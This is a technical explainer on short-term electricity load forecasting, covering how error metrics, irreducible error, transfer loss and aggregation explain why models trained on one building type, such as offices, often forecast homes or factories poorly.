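# Short-term electricity load forecasting across building types: why accuracy on one kind of consumer often fails to transfer

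## What a load forecast is and how consumers differ

A short-term load forecast predicts how much electricity consumers will use, from an hour to a few days ahead, and can cover anything from one flat to a whole country. Load is the power that consumers draw, measured in kilowatts (kW). An hourly meter records the energy used in each hour, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), so a reading of 3 kWh means that the average load in that hour was 3 kW.

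A machine-learning model that forecasts load well for one kind of consumer often does poorly on another. One reason is that some consumers have a larger irreducible error, the error that even the best possible forecast from the given inputs would make. The other is transfer loss, the extra error that results when the model has learned a relation that does not hold for the new consumer.

### Who uses the forecasts

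Generation has to match demand at every moment, so the heaviest users of load forecasts are the operators who keep that balance across a control area. Great Britain's operator, NESO, forecasts demand from real time to a year ahead, both nationally and at each point where the transmission network feeds a local distribution network. According to NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), these forecasts are used to predict how power will flow through the network and to decide how much reserve to buy. NESO estimates a saving of £2.5 million a month from setting its reserve with forecasts that include their own uncertainty. It also publishes the daily *Day Ahead Demand Forecast* (2019), which helps electricity companies balance what they have bought against what their customers will use. The equivalent bodies in the United States, called balancing authorities, forecast demand for every hour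 of the next day, according to the documentation of Catalyst Cooperative's *core eia930 hourly operations*.

A utility needs to forecast the demand of its own customers, many of whom have no continuously read meter. For these customers, German utilities and network operators use standard load profiles, which give a typical daily curve for each class of similar consumers, scaled to the customer's annual use. The software package *standardlastprofile* distributes these curves for households, commercial customers and farms. BDEW, the industry association responsible for the profiles, issued new ones in *Hinweise zu den aktualisierten Standardlastprofilen Strom* (2025), with separate curves for workdays, Saturdays, and Sundays or holidays in each month. The previous set, from 1999, had become less accurate because shop opening hours had changed and some customers now generated their own power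 or ran flexible equipment.

The low-voltage feeder, further down the grid, is the line that serves a street. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (Haben, Arora and colleagues, 2021) puts the average feeder at about 50 households. Feeder forecasts help network operators avoid overloads and schedule batteries, while a forecast for one building helps its manager limit peaks in demand (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*).

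### From a week of readings to 24 values

Suppose it is midnight on Sunday and a building manager wants Monday's load, hour by hour. The forecast horizon is then 24 hours. The model's first input is the context, the stretch of past load it receives when making the forecast: here the last 168 hourly readings, which is one week. Its other inputs are covariates, such as the temperature, the hour, the day of the week and a marker for public holidays. Covariates are available for the past week and also for the day ahead, since the calendar is certain and a weather service supplies the temperature forecast. Out come 24 values. In symbols, with $x$ for past load, $z$ for covariates and $\hat y$ for forecast load,

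$$(\hat y_{t+1},\dots,\hat y_{t+24}) = f_\theta(x_{t-167},\dots,x_t;\; z_{t-167},\dots,z_{t+24}).$$

The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. During training, the computer runs the model on past weeks, compares its output with what the building then used, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Sliding the window forward by a day gives another training example, so six months of readings yield about 180.

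*BuildingsBench* (Emami, Sahu and Graf, 2023), a widely used test collection, uses this same 168-hour context and 24-hour horizon, but without weather inputs. Hertel and colleagues forecast 96 hours ahead and included weather, but for two of their three datasets they used a reconstruction of the weather that actually occurred. They caution that this may make their errors unrealistically low, because daily operation relies on forecast temperatures.

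Several kinds of model can serve as $f$. Linear regression computes each future hour as a weighted sum of the inputs, so forecasting 24 hours from 168 past readings takes 4,032 weights. Gradient-boosted trees, of which LightGBM is a common implementation, add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. Recurrent networks process the week one hour at a time and carry an internal state forward. In an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, gates control how much of that state to keep and how much to overwrite. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler variant with fewer gates. A transformer takes in all the hours of the context at once and uses attention to compute how much weight each should have in the forecast for a given hour. Many foundation models, which developers pretrain on time series from many fields for use on new series, are also transformers.

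The minimum standard for all of these is to beat a persistence forecast, which repeats past load. Emami and colleagues used the previous day's load, the load on the same day a week earlier, and an hour-by-hour average of the previous seven days. Hertel and colleagues copied the most recent day of the same type, so a Monday forecast repeats Friday's load rather than Sunday's.

A local model is trained on a single building or series. *Transformer Training Strategies for Forecasting Multiple Load Time Series* (2023) found that most load-forecasting research used local models. A global model is trained on many series and uses the same parameters for all of them, so it can distinguish an office from a home only through its inputs, chiefly the recent load. It can therefore be used on a building that was not in its training data.

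Such a forecast is called zero-shot because the model has not trained on data from the target building. The model still receives the building's recent load as context, but its parameters don't change. Fine-tuning instead continues training an existing model on data from the target building. In *BuildingsBench*, a zero-shot model gets the last week of readings from the new building, and a fine-tuned model gets six months. Testing zero-shot accuracy requires held-out buildings, whose data was not used in training.

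### How the load of different consumers behaves

An office's load follows its opening hours. Fias, Hashmi and Deconinck (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in load profiles with rising EV and PV adoption*, analysed a Belgian office building whose load climbed during working hours on weekdays and stayed mostly flat at weekends. On weekdays the load was above 115 kW for 95% of the time and peaked at 300 kW, less than three times as much, so a good deal of the building's equipment evidently runs around the clock. *Short-term Load Forecasting at Different Aggregation Levels with Predictability Analysis* (2019) also attributes the steadier pattern of smaller businesses, compared with single homes, to fixed working hours, although one of the four businesses it plots looks close to random.

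In term time, a school's load looks much like that of an office with a shorter day, but during school holidays it can stay near the weekend level for weeks. A marker for public holidays misses most of those days, so a forecaster also needs the term calendar. The US government's energy statistics agency attributes lower national demand at weekends to the closing of schools and many businesses (EIA, 2020).

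Factories have no single load shape. Fias and colleagues sorted 50 German industrial load records into three patterns. Some sites, typically the largest users, ran at a steady level day and night. Others were stable apart from a deep dip in the early morning, and others used far more during working hours. The load depends on the production process and the shift plan, and its scale varies widely. The example site for the steady pattern used 16,862 megawatt-hours a year, while the one for the morning-dip pattern used 76. General-purpose load profiles are little help for factories. *Assessment of the regionalised demand response potential in Germany* (2020) found no standard load profiles for individual industrial processes and had to assume a constant daily load for the energy-intensive ones.

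Household demand follows a regular pattern only when many homes are added together. *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand* (2025) used statistical methods to extract a household curve from Italian grid load. The curve has a small peak at 10:00 to 11:00 and a higher one around 19:00 to 20:00, and it is flatter at weekends. In Irish meter data, Haben and colleagues found fairly smooth profiles for groups of more than 100 households and increasingly irregular ones for smaller groups. A single home's demand is mostly a low background load with bursts from appliances such as a kettle, an oven or a washing machine, and the timing of those bursts depends on what a few people happen to do that day. One Flemish home in the Fias study used about 2,500 kWh a year, an average of under 0.3 kW. Its peak was 5.47 kW, roughly fifty times the level its demand exceeded 95% of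 the time.

A car charger adds a block of load that can be much larger than everything else in the house. When Fias and colleagues added simulated charging at 7 kW to that same home, its peak rose to 10.78 kW and its annual use nearly tripled. The hard part for a forecaster is predicting when the car will charge, since the previous day's load is a poor guide. *Electric Vehicle Identification from Behind Smart Meter Data* (2025) describes charging as a sudden rise that lasts a few hours, does not occur every day, and for some owners starts after midnight, when electricity is cheaper. Norwegian records in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) show about 194 charging sessions per user per year, or roughly one every other day, but with a standard deviation of 131.

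Meter readings alone do not reliably show whether a home has an electric car. Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Uncovering Residential PV–EV Co-Adoption from Smart-Meter Data*, grouped the daily load curves of Australian homes and found morning spikes, evening spikes and overnight plateaus among those with electric cars. Homes with neither an electric car nor solar panels also had an overnight plateau that could be mistaken for charging.

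Summing the load of many cars lowers the peak per car. In *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (2026), a Swedish study of 139 cars, the average car peaked at 7.1 kW when charging at home, but the combined load peaked at only 1.17 kW per car because the cars did not all charge at once. The feeder operator and the homeowner therefore face quite different forecasting problems, even with the same cars.

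### Measuring the error

Let $y_i$ be the actual load in hour $i$, $\hat y_i$ the forecast, $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ the miss, $N$ the number of hours and $\bar y$ the average actual load. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_N|}{N},\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+\dots+e_N^2}{N}}.$$

Both are in the units of the load. RMSE squares each miss before averaging, so a few large misses weigh more than many small ones. To compare consumers of different sizes, researchers convert the error to a percentage, most often with the normalised RMSE (NRMSE) or the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE):

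$$\text{NRMSE}=100\times\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\bar y},\qquad \text{SMAPE}=\frac{200}{N}\left(\frac{|e_1|}{y_1+\hat y_1}+\dots+\frac{|e_N|}{y_N+\hat y_N}\right).$$

For a home that averages 1 kWh an hour, a forecast with an RMSE of 0.7 kWh has an NRMSE of 70%. For an office that averages 200 kWh an hour, a forecast with an RMSE of 20 kWh has an NRMSE of 10%.

| | Average hourly use | RMSE | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
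| Home | 1 kWh | 0.7 kWh | 70% |
| Office | 200 kWh | 20 kWh | 10% |

The home's forecast is seven times worse than the office's by percentage, but the office's is almost thirty times worse in kilowatt-hours. A supplier that must buy power to cover its forecasting errors pays by the kilowatt-hour, so it should worry about the office. Someone sizing a battery for the home cares how large the error is relative to the home's own use. The example home resembles a real house in Sceaux, near Paris, for which Emami and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.72 kWh and an NRMSE of 66.57%.

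The same reversal appears between levels of the grid. The standard transformer that Hertel and colleagues tested had an MAE of 3.18 kW on low-voltage feeders and 40.6 kW on individual Portuguese electricity customers. As a share of average load, however, the error was larger for the feeders, at 19.2% compared with 8.0% for the customers. For a whole German control area, the MAE was 143.6 MW, or 2.2% of average load.

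Percentage errors can also mislead. SMAPE divides by the load in each hour, so hours with little load can dominate it. If a household uses 0.1 kWh in an hour overnight and the forecast was 0.3 kWh, the error is 100%, although the miss is trivial. NRMSE avoids this by dividing once, by the average load, but it becomes unreliable when that average is near zero, as it can be for a home whose solar panels export about as much as it draws.

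Forecasts for single homes also face what Haben and colleagues call the double-penalty effect. Imagine a home that uses 0.5 kWh in every hour except 19:00, when it uses 3 kWh. A forecast that gets the peak's size right but places it at 18:00 is wrong in two hours, and its RMSE over the day is 0.72 kWh. A flat forecast of 0.5 kWh is wrong in only one hour and has a lower RMSE of 0.51 kWh, though it would be useless to anyone preparing for the peak. The persistence results of Emami and colleagues fit this account. On real homes, copying yesterday's load gave a median NRMSE of 98.4% and averaging the past seven days gave 77.9%, while on commercial buildings the two methods were nearly level, at 17.0% and 16.7%.

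A forecast can express uncertainty by assigning probabilities to a range of loads instead of predicting a single value. Such forecasts are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible level of load, the CRPS compares the forecast probability that the actual load will be at or below that level with the outcome, which is 0 for levels below the actual load and 1 for all others. It then adds up the squared differences. A narrow forecast near the actual load scores close to zero, the best possible score, but a narrow forecast far from it scores worse than one that spread its probability more widely. If the forecast puts all its probability on a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

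The CRPS is therefore in kilowatt-hours and, like RMSE, favours small consumers. Emami and colleagues obtained a median CRPS of 5.23 on real commercial buildings and 0.072 on real homes with the transformer that forecast a bell-shaped distribution for each hour. But the NRMSE of the same forecasts was 13.3% for the commercial buildings and 79.3% for the homes.

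## Why theory predicts uneven accuracy and poor transfer

The *BuildingsBench* transformer has a much larger percentage error on homes than on commercial buildings. The model may have learned the wrong thing about homes, or their electricity use may simply be erratic. Either would raise the percentage error, so the error alone can't show which is responsible. A few lines of algebra can separate the two effects.

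### Splitting the error in two

Let $X$ stand for everything the model receives, context and covariates together, let $Y$ be the load in one future hour, and let $f(X)$ be the forecast. Suppose that the target class is homes. Over all the cases in which a home presents the inputs $x$, the load has some average $m_T(x)$, which statisticians call the conditional mean. No other forecast from those inputs has a lower average squared error. The error of the actual forecast is then the distance from the load to the conditional mean, plus the distance from the conditional mean to the forecast:

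$$Y-f(X)=\big[Y-m_T(X)\big]+\big[m_T(X)-f(X)\big].$$

Now square both sides and average over the target class. The cross product drops out, because for any fixed inputs the second bracket is a fixed number and the first averages zero. That leaves

$$E_T\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{E_T\big[\mathrm{Var}_T(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{E_T\big[(m_T(X)-f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{squared gap}}.$$

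The left side is the square of the RMSE. A perfect model would reduce the squared gap to zero, leaving only the irreducible error, which does not depend on the model.

A model trained on another class, say offices, estimates the conditional mean of offices, $m_S$. With enough data and flexibility it converges to $m_S$, and the squared gap becomes the transfer loss, $E_T[(m_T(X)-m_S(X))^2]$. In practice, the model also differs from $m_S$ because its training data are limited, and this learning error can add to the transfer loss or happen to cancel part of it.

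Suppose an imported model forecasts a home that averages 1 kWh an hour. The irreducible part is 0.70 kWh and the gap is 0.20 kWh, both as root mean squares. The RMSE is $\sqrt{0.70^2+0.20^2}=0.73$ kWh, so closing the gap would only lower the NRMSE from 73% to 70%. Suppose the same model also forecasts an office, where the irreducible part is 8% of average load and the gap is 20%. The office's NRMSE is 21.5%, less than a third of the home's, but transfer failed at the office because the right model would lower its NRMSE to 8%.

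High error on homes doesn't by itself prove that transfer failed, because some of that error may be irreducible. It is more informative to compare a model trained elsewhere with one trained on the building itself, testing both on that building. If both receive the same inputs, they have the same irreducible error, and subtracting one mean squared error from the other removes it. If the building's own model does much better, better training could reduce the error of the model trained elsewhere. The difference tends to understate the possible improvement, since the building's own model has some learning error too.

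The irreducible error depends on the forecast's inputs. If past load is the only input, the hour at which a driver plugs in a car may look random. Adding the car's battery level would make that hour easier to predict, so part of the error would no longer be irreducible.

### Three ways in which consumers can differ

One kind of distribution shift changes only the inputs. Suppose that electric heating adds 0.1 kW for every degree below 15 °C in both a mild city and a cold one. A model trained in the mild city, where the temperature never fell below freezing, has learned a relation that also holds in the cold one. Of the three kinds of shift that Storkey and Sugiyama list in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, only this one leaves the relation between input and output unchanged.

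The model can still be wrong, because it has to extrapolate. Boosted trees give a constant output below the coldest temperature in their training data, so at −10 °C they would predict about 1.5 kW of heating when the true figure is 2.5 kW. A model too simple for the true relation has a similar problem. If a load rises in both hot and cold weather, the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on which weather was common in training. Both are learning errors, which could be fixed by training the trees on data from colder days and replacing the straight line with a more flexible model.

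In *RESCAST-100K*, Dhruva, Siddique and colleagues (2026) simulated about 100,000 American homes and found that the distributions of total load, heating and cooling load, and indoor temperature differed between five climate zones. Homes in cold places tend to have thicker insulation and different heating equipment, so a one-degree drop below freezing doesn't add the same load everywhere.

A change in the relation between inputs and load causes transfer loss. For example, an office and a home may both use their normal amount of electricity on Friday, but on Saturday the office is nearly empty and the home is busier than usual. If Friday's load is the only input, the correct forecast from the same input is a fall for the office and a rise for the home. Training on more office data won't improve the home forecast, because it only fits the model more closely to the office's pattern.

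The third possibility is a change in the consumer mix. Offices and homes each behave as they did before, but their shares of the load differ from those in the training data. This happens to a utility when it wins new customers, and to a feeder operator when a developer turns offices into flats. Storkey and Sugiyama describe it as a change in the proportions of hidden sources and argue that most shifts could be described this way.

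### What a pooled model learns

A model trained on several classes together, with squared error, aims at the average load over all training examples with the same inputs. If $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data and $p_c(x)$ is how often that class presents the inputs $x$, this average is

$$m_{\text{pool}}(x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,m_c(x),\qquad P(c\mid x)=\frac{\pi_c\,p_c(x)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(x)}.$$

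The weight $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a consumer with inputs $x$ belongs to class $c$. If the inputs have the same distribution in every class, each weight equals that class's share of the training data.

Suppose all buildings have the same load on Friday, but on Saturday every office uses 0.3 times that load and every home uses 1.2 times. A model whose only input is Friday's load must make the same forecast for every building. If 80% of the training buildings are offices, it predicts $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times1.2=0.48$ times Friday's load, which is correct on average for that group. If the model is then used where only 30% of the buildings are offices, the true average is $0.3\times0.3+0.7\times1.2=0.93$, so the forecast covers only about half of the demand, even though offices and homes each use the same load as before.

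| | 80% offices, as in training | 30% offices |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for every building | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| True average | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Mean squared error per building | 0.130 | 0.373 |
| Irreducible part | 0.130 | 0.170 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 0.203 |

The irreducible part of the error arises because a model that uses only Friday's load can't distinguish offices from homes. Adding the building's class as an input would remove both parts of the error, because the model would then predict 0.3 for offices and 1.2 for homes, whatever the mix.

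The label can be an explicit input to the model. Dhruva and colleagues, for example, provide more than 40 fixed attributes for each home, such as floor area, wall type and heating system. But a label helps only if the training data contain that class, because a model trained without any factories cannot learn how the label "factory" relates to electricity use.

Context can do much the same job as a label. A week of past load includes the previous Saturday, which usually reveals whether the building is an office or a home. Suppose the previous Saturday was idle at 95% of offices and busy at 95% of homes. If a building's previous Saturday was busy, the model trained on 80% offices now estimates a 17% chance that it is an office and predicts 1.04. The correct forecast under the new mix would be 1.18, so the error due to the mix has shrunk from 0.45 to 0.14. Context can also mislead, as in the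 first week of term, when a school's previous week was idle.

Assuming that the test data come from a single class can produce larger errors than ignoring the difference between training and test data. Storkey and Sugiyama generated 100 artificial datasets from two linear relations, mixed in different proportions for training and testing. A model that ignored the change in proportions had a mean squared error of 0.88. Their own method, which uses the test inputs to estimate which training examples are relevant, had an error of 0.61. Choosing the one relation whose inputs best matched the test data gave an error of 2.86.

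Whoever assembles a training set also chooses its mix of consumers, perhaps without meaning to. In the pooled training that Dhruva and colleagues describe, each group's weight is proportional to its number of samples. They simulated roughly 2,000 homes for every state so that small states would not be under-represented. That makes sense for testing whether models generalise, but it gives Wyoming the same weight as California, even though a national forecast would cover many more homes in California.

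### Why many homes are easier than one

Suppose that $N$ homes each have the average load $\mu$, and split each home's forecast error into two parts. An independent part, with standard deviation $s\mu$, comes from things like kettles and showers. A shared part, with standard deviation $t\mu$, hits all the homes at once, as when the weather forecast misses a cold snap. In the total, the independent errors largely cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to $N$. The shared errors all point the same way, and their variance grows as $N^2$. Dividing by the total load gives

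$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\sqrt{N s^2\mu^2+N^2t^2\mu^2}}{N\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N}+t^2}.$$

With $s=80\%$ and $t=2\%$, the error is 80% for one home, about 8.2% for 100 homes and 2.2% for 10,000. The independent and shared parts of the error are equal at 1,600 homes, and adding more homes beyond that reduces the error only slightly.

Transfer loss can behave like a shared error. If a model wrongly expects a quiet Saturday in every home, its errors all have the same sign and don't cancel when the homes are added together. If such a mistake equals 10% of average load, it raises the error from 80% to 80.6% for a single home, but from 2.2% to 10.2% for 10,000 homes. A badly transferred model may therefore show little extra error on individual meters and still make the forecast for a whole supply area much less accurate.

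Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting on Varying Levels*, measured the effect of grouping with a year of hourly readings from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. They drew random groups of homes in 56 sizes, from a single home to more than 100,000, with 50 groups of each size. They then forecast each group's total load and fitted the curve

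$$\text{NRMSE}(W)=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{W^{p}}+\alpha_1},$$

where $W$ is the group's average hourly use in kWh. The average home used 1.05 kWh an hour, so $W$ is roughly the number of homes. Simple theory puts the exponent $p$ at 1, and $\sqrt{\alpha_1}$ is the floor that the error approaches in very large groups.

For forecasts one hour ahead, from a simple regression on the last hour and the same hour of the previous day, the exponent came out at 0.89 and the floor at 2.1%. Sevlian and Rajagopal define the critical load as the point where the two terms under the root are equal, and they put it at about 2.2 MWh an hour, or some 2,000 homes. For the whole of the next day, using a method that also took in temperature, they obtained

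$$\text{NRMSE}(W)=\sqrt{\frac{3562}{W}+41.9}.$$

The error floor is now 6.5%, and the critical load is only 85 kWh, or around 80 homes. This critical load is a little misleading, as the paper points out. The formula still gives an error of 9.2% at 85 kWh, and the curve visibly flattens only at about 1 MWh, or 1,000 homes, where the error is 6.7%.

The paper calls the floor "irreducible", but it changed with the method. Adding two more past hours to the one-hour regression lowered it from 2.1% to 1.2%. The same regression had a floor of 10.9% at four hours ahead, well above the other method's 6.5% for a full day. Forecasting four hours ahead is very unlikely to be harder than forecasting a full day, so much of that 10.9% must come from the model and its inputs. The paper's derivation allows for this, because a floor can come from correlated customer errors, a model that misses the average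 load shape, or both, and the fitted curve doesn't show which.

The independent part of the error hardly depended on the method. For a load of 1 kWh, it was between 53% and 56% for all five one-hour methods, which included linear regressions and neural networks. Sevlian and Rajagopal conclude that most methods for very small groups are just fitting noise, a claim they admit is somewhat controversial. The tests by Emami and colleagues are consistent with this, since their transformer did no better on individual homes than an average of the previous seven days. But none of these models had data on who was at home, so better inputs might still improve the forecasts.

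Sevlian and Rajagopal repeated the analysis with small and medium-sized businesses, which used 8.94 kWh an hour on average, and got nearly the same curve as for homes. At that load, the business formula gives a one-hour error of about 19%. The error is 20% for a group of homes with the same total load and 53% for one average home. On this evidence, much of the difference in accuracy between homes and businesses comes from size. Sevlian and Rajagopal suggest that every building's load consists of many tasks of similar size, so a large building is like several small ones added together.

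Size is not the only factor, though. With the same method, the independent part was about a third larger for homes near the coast than for homes inland, perhaps because inland homes use more air conditioning, which runs for hours at a time. A car charger also breaks the assumption of similar tasks. If many cars start charging when the same cheap tariff begins, their forecast errors are no longer independent either.

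### Measuring forecastability in advance

It would be useful to know how predictable a load is before training anything. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series*, take the irreducible error as a share of the load's total variance and subtract it from one:

$$P=1-\frac{E\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+h}\mid \text{context})\right]}{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+h})}.$$

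Here $H$ is the forecast horizon. A value of 1 means the past fully determines the future, and 0 means the past does not help predict it. Calculating the value requires knowing the process that generated the data, so Shu and Lampos could do it only for artificial series.

A common substitute is the spectral-entropy forecastability index, which Goerg (2012), in *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*, introduced. The idea is that a regular load concentrates its variation in a few cycles, such as the day and the week, while noise spreads it over all of them. Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, compute the index for energy data by subtracting the average load and applying a Fourier transform, which breaks the series into $m$ cycles of different frequency. If $F_k$ is the coefficient of cycle $k$, then

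$$p_k=\frac{|F_k|^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}|F_j|^2},\qquad \phi=1-\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k\log p_k}{\log m}.$$

Each $p_k$ is that cycle's share of the variation. The numerator of the fraction is the entropy of these shares, which reaches its maximum of $\log m$ when all the shares are equal. White noise therefore has an index of 0 and a pure sine wave has an index of 1.

The index is a better guide to predictability than how much a load varies. Obermeier and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, and warn that a high value doesn't necessarily mean low predictability. An office that swings between 50 and 300 kW at the same times each day varies a lot but is easy to forecast. The index also tracked forecast error closely in their tests of foundation models.

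The index can still be a very poor guide to how predictable a load is. An office whose week repeats exactly is perfectly predictable, but many cycles are needed to describe its sharp switching on and off. If its variation were spread evenly over 10 cycles out of 1,000, the index would be only 0.67. A factory that runs at a constant 100 kW with 1 kW of random noise scores 0 because the index ignores the average level, even though a forecast of 100 kW would have an NRMSE of 1%.

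The formula also contains no covariates, so a heating load that follows irregular weather looks unpredictable even if the forecaster has a good weather forecast. It ignores the lengths of the context and the horizon, so it gives the same number for the next hour and the next day. Goerg notes that it assumes a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and that it captures all the dependence on the past only if the data are Gaussian. It can miss nonlinear patterns altogether. For example, the rule $x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$ produces a series with a flat spectrum, even though each value exactly determines the next.

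Shu and Lampos propose a score that avoids several of these problems. For each stretch of history, including the inputs, it finds the most similar stretches and checks whether what followed them moved in the same direction. The score had a correlation of 0.963 with true predictability on the artificial series. But when they trained weather models at one location and tested them at others, the score from the training data had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' performance. Including the test data in the calculation raised the correlation to 0.68. None of the five other measures they tried, including the spectral ones, had a correlation above 0.11 when calculated from training data alone. Their tests were on weather, not load, but the decomposition gives a reason to expect the same for load, because a score calculated on offices describes the irreducible error of offices and provides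 no information about how homes behave.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Learning theory has a general result on training in one domain and predicting in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that the error in the target domain is at most the sum of four things:

- the model's error in the source domain;
- a measure of how much the inputs of the two domains differ;
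- an allowance for estimating that difference from a finite sample;
- the combined error, over both domains, of the single model that does best on the two together.

A researcher can estimate the difference in inputs without knowing any outcomes in the target domain, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the combined error of the best joint model is large, no single model suits both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to work.

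In the Saturday example, the model could be asked to predict whether Saturday's load will exceed half of normal. The answer is always no for offices and always yes for homes, but Friday's load looks the same in both. The inputs don't differ, and a model trained on offices makes no errors on offices, so only the error of the best joint model reflects the failure on homes. Nobody can calculate that error without knowing the homes' Saturday loads. It can also be large because household load is noisy, so it combines two causes that the decomposition separates.

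The bound is also too loose to be much use numerically. Ben-David and colleagues derived it for yes-or-no classification, where the error is the share of wrong answers. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended this kind of bound to a wide family of other error measures, but it still has to cover the worst case. Even for a simple linear classifier on 168 hourly readings, with 10,000 sample weeks from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling allowance alone is about 2.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take about nine million independent weeks from each domain, but the weeks in a load dataset usually overlap and come from the same few buildings.

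## Comparisons that train a separate model for each building

The most common way to compare consumer classes is to fit a separate model to each building and test it on other days from the same building. Each model is trained without data from other consumers, so its error doesn't include any accuracy lost in transfer. These comparisons are a good guide to which consumers are hard to forecast, but they provide almost no evidence about transfer.

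### One network fitted to ten buildings

In *Kolmogorov–Arnold recurrent network for short term load forecasting across diverse consumers*, Danish and Grolinger (2025) tried to design a network that would suit every kind of consumer. They compared this network, KARN, with a plain recurrent network (RNN), a GRU and an LSTM.

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a learned number, and each neuron applies a fixed curve to the sum of its inputs. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a separate curve for every connection and adds up the results. It is named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. The curves are splines, made of short polynomial pieces joined at grid points. More grid points allow a more detailed curve.

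KARN adds a memory to this. At each hour $t$ it updates an internal state $h_t$ from the previous state and the new inputs $x_t$:

$$h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x_t) + w_s\sum_i c_i B_i(x_t) + \text{bias}.$$

SiLU is a fixed smooth curve, $x/(1+e^{-x})$. The $B_i$ are the spline pieces, and training sets their sizes $c_i$ along with the weights. A final layer converts the state into the forecast. Danish and Grolinger argue that this design avoids vanishing gradients, the tendency of plain recurrent networks to lose the influence of early hours during training. The equation gives some reason to doubt this, because the memory passes through the same matrix $W_h$ every hour. If the matrix shrinks part of the state to 80% of its size each hour, about 0.5% of that part remains after 24 hours.

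All four networks received the previous 24 hours of load, temperature and calendar data and forecast the next 24 hours. Danish and Grolinger trained each network on the first 60% of a building's record, chose its settings on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%. They searched for the best settings separately for each network and building. The search covered 54 combinations for each of the older networks. KARN has two extra settings, the degree of the splines and the number of grid points, so its full grid would have had up to 2,106 combinations, which gave it more chances of a good fit.

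| Building | Test days | SMAPE of KARN | Best SMAPE among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 146 | 3.55% | 3.77% (LSTM) |
| Medical clinic | 146 | 3.71% | 4.05% (LSTM) |
| Retail store | 146 | 7.17% | 7.56% (LSTM) |
| Factory | 146 | 8.52% | 7.67% (LSTM) |
| Student residence 2 | 335 | 8.93% | 8.14% (GRU) |
| Student residence 1 | 335 | 9.40% | 9.12% (LSTM) |
| House 2, detached | 43 | 19.29% | 32.53% (LSTM) |
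| House 3, detached, with an electric vehicle | 43 | 28.73% | 31.71% (LSTM) |
| House 4, townhouse | 43 | 39.39% | 39.75% (LSTM) |
| House 1, detached | 225 | 44.88% | 48.28% (LSTM) |

The building affected the error far more than the choice of network did. KARN and the LSTM both had errors almost 13 times as high in House 1 as in the office, while within any one building the worst network's error was at most about twice the best one's. A building's size can also matter more than its class. The student residences are homes, but each houses over 400 students, and their errors are close to the factory's.

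The order of the four houses depends heavily on the error measure. House 2 has the lowest SMAPE but the highest mean absolute error, at 0.38, presumably in kilowatt-hours. The townhouse has the second-highest SMAPE but the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.28. The home with the electric vehicle, where charging adds large spikes, had the highest RMSE of the four for KARN, at 0.54, but not the highest SMAPE. Part of the reason may be that SMAPE divides by the load, which charging raises.

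Which network is most accurate also depends on the error measure. KARN had the lowest SMAPE in seven of the ten buildings. It had the lowest mean absolute error in six and tied for lowest in one, and the lowest RMSE in five and tied in one. At the factory, its mean absolute error was 13% higher than the LSTM's but its RMSE was 36% higher, so it must have made some very large errors there. KARN also took roughly twice as long to train as the LSTM. Some of its leads were small enough that a different test period might reverse them. Because the ten buildings include only one office, one clinic and one factory, the effect of those building types cannot be separated from the effects of the particular buildings.

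KARN's clearest advantage was at House 2, where its SMAPE was 13 percentage points lower than the LSTM's. This house used less electricity in April and May, and its load jumped after June. Its record ran only from March to August 2021, so the training data came mostly from before the jump and the test data from after it. The older networks may have failed to adjust to the higher load. A persistence forecast would have adjusted within a day, but Danish and Grolinger did not include one. Without that baseline, it isn't clear whether KARN's 19.29% is good for this house, or whether 3.55% is good for an office whose load may repeat almost exactly.

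### Homes, schools and supermarkets

An earlier comparison in Germany, from 2021, did include a persistence forecast as a baseline, which repeated the load from the week before. The researchers used quarter-hourly records from 19 homes, 20 schools and 20 supermarkets to forecast the next day's load. They tested seven individual methods and the median of the seven forecasts.

The seven individual methods included linear regression, nearest-neighbour regression, an LSTM and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Nearest-neighbour regression averages the loads from past moments with similar inputs. The MLP is a simple neural network without memory, and here it had one hidden layer. Each model trained on the four months before the day it forecast. The test days came from different seasons and included workdays, weekends, school holidays and public holidays.

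| | Homes | Schools | Supermarkets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Test days | 68 | 68 | 52 |
| Correlation with load one week earlier | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| NRMSE of last week's load | 141% | about 37% | 28% |
| Best individual method | Nearest-neighbour | MLP | MLP |
| NRMSE of that method | 101% | 28% | 18% |
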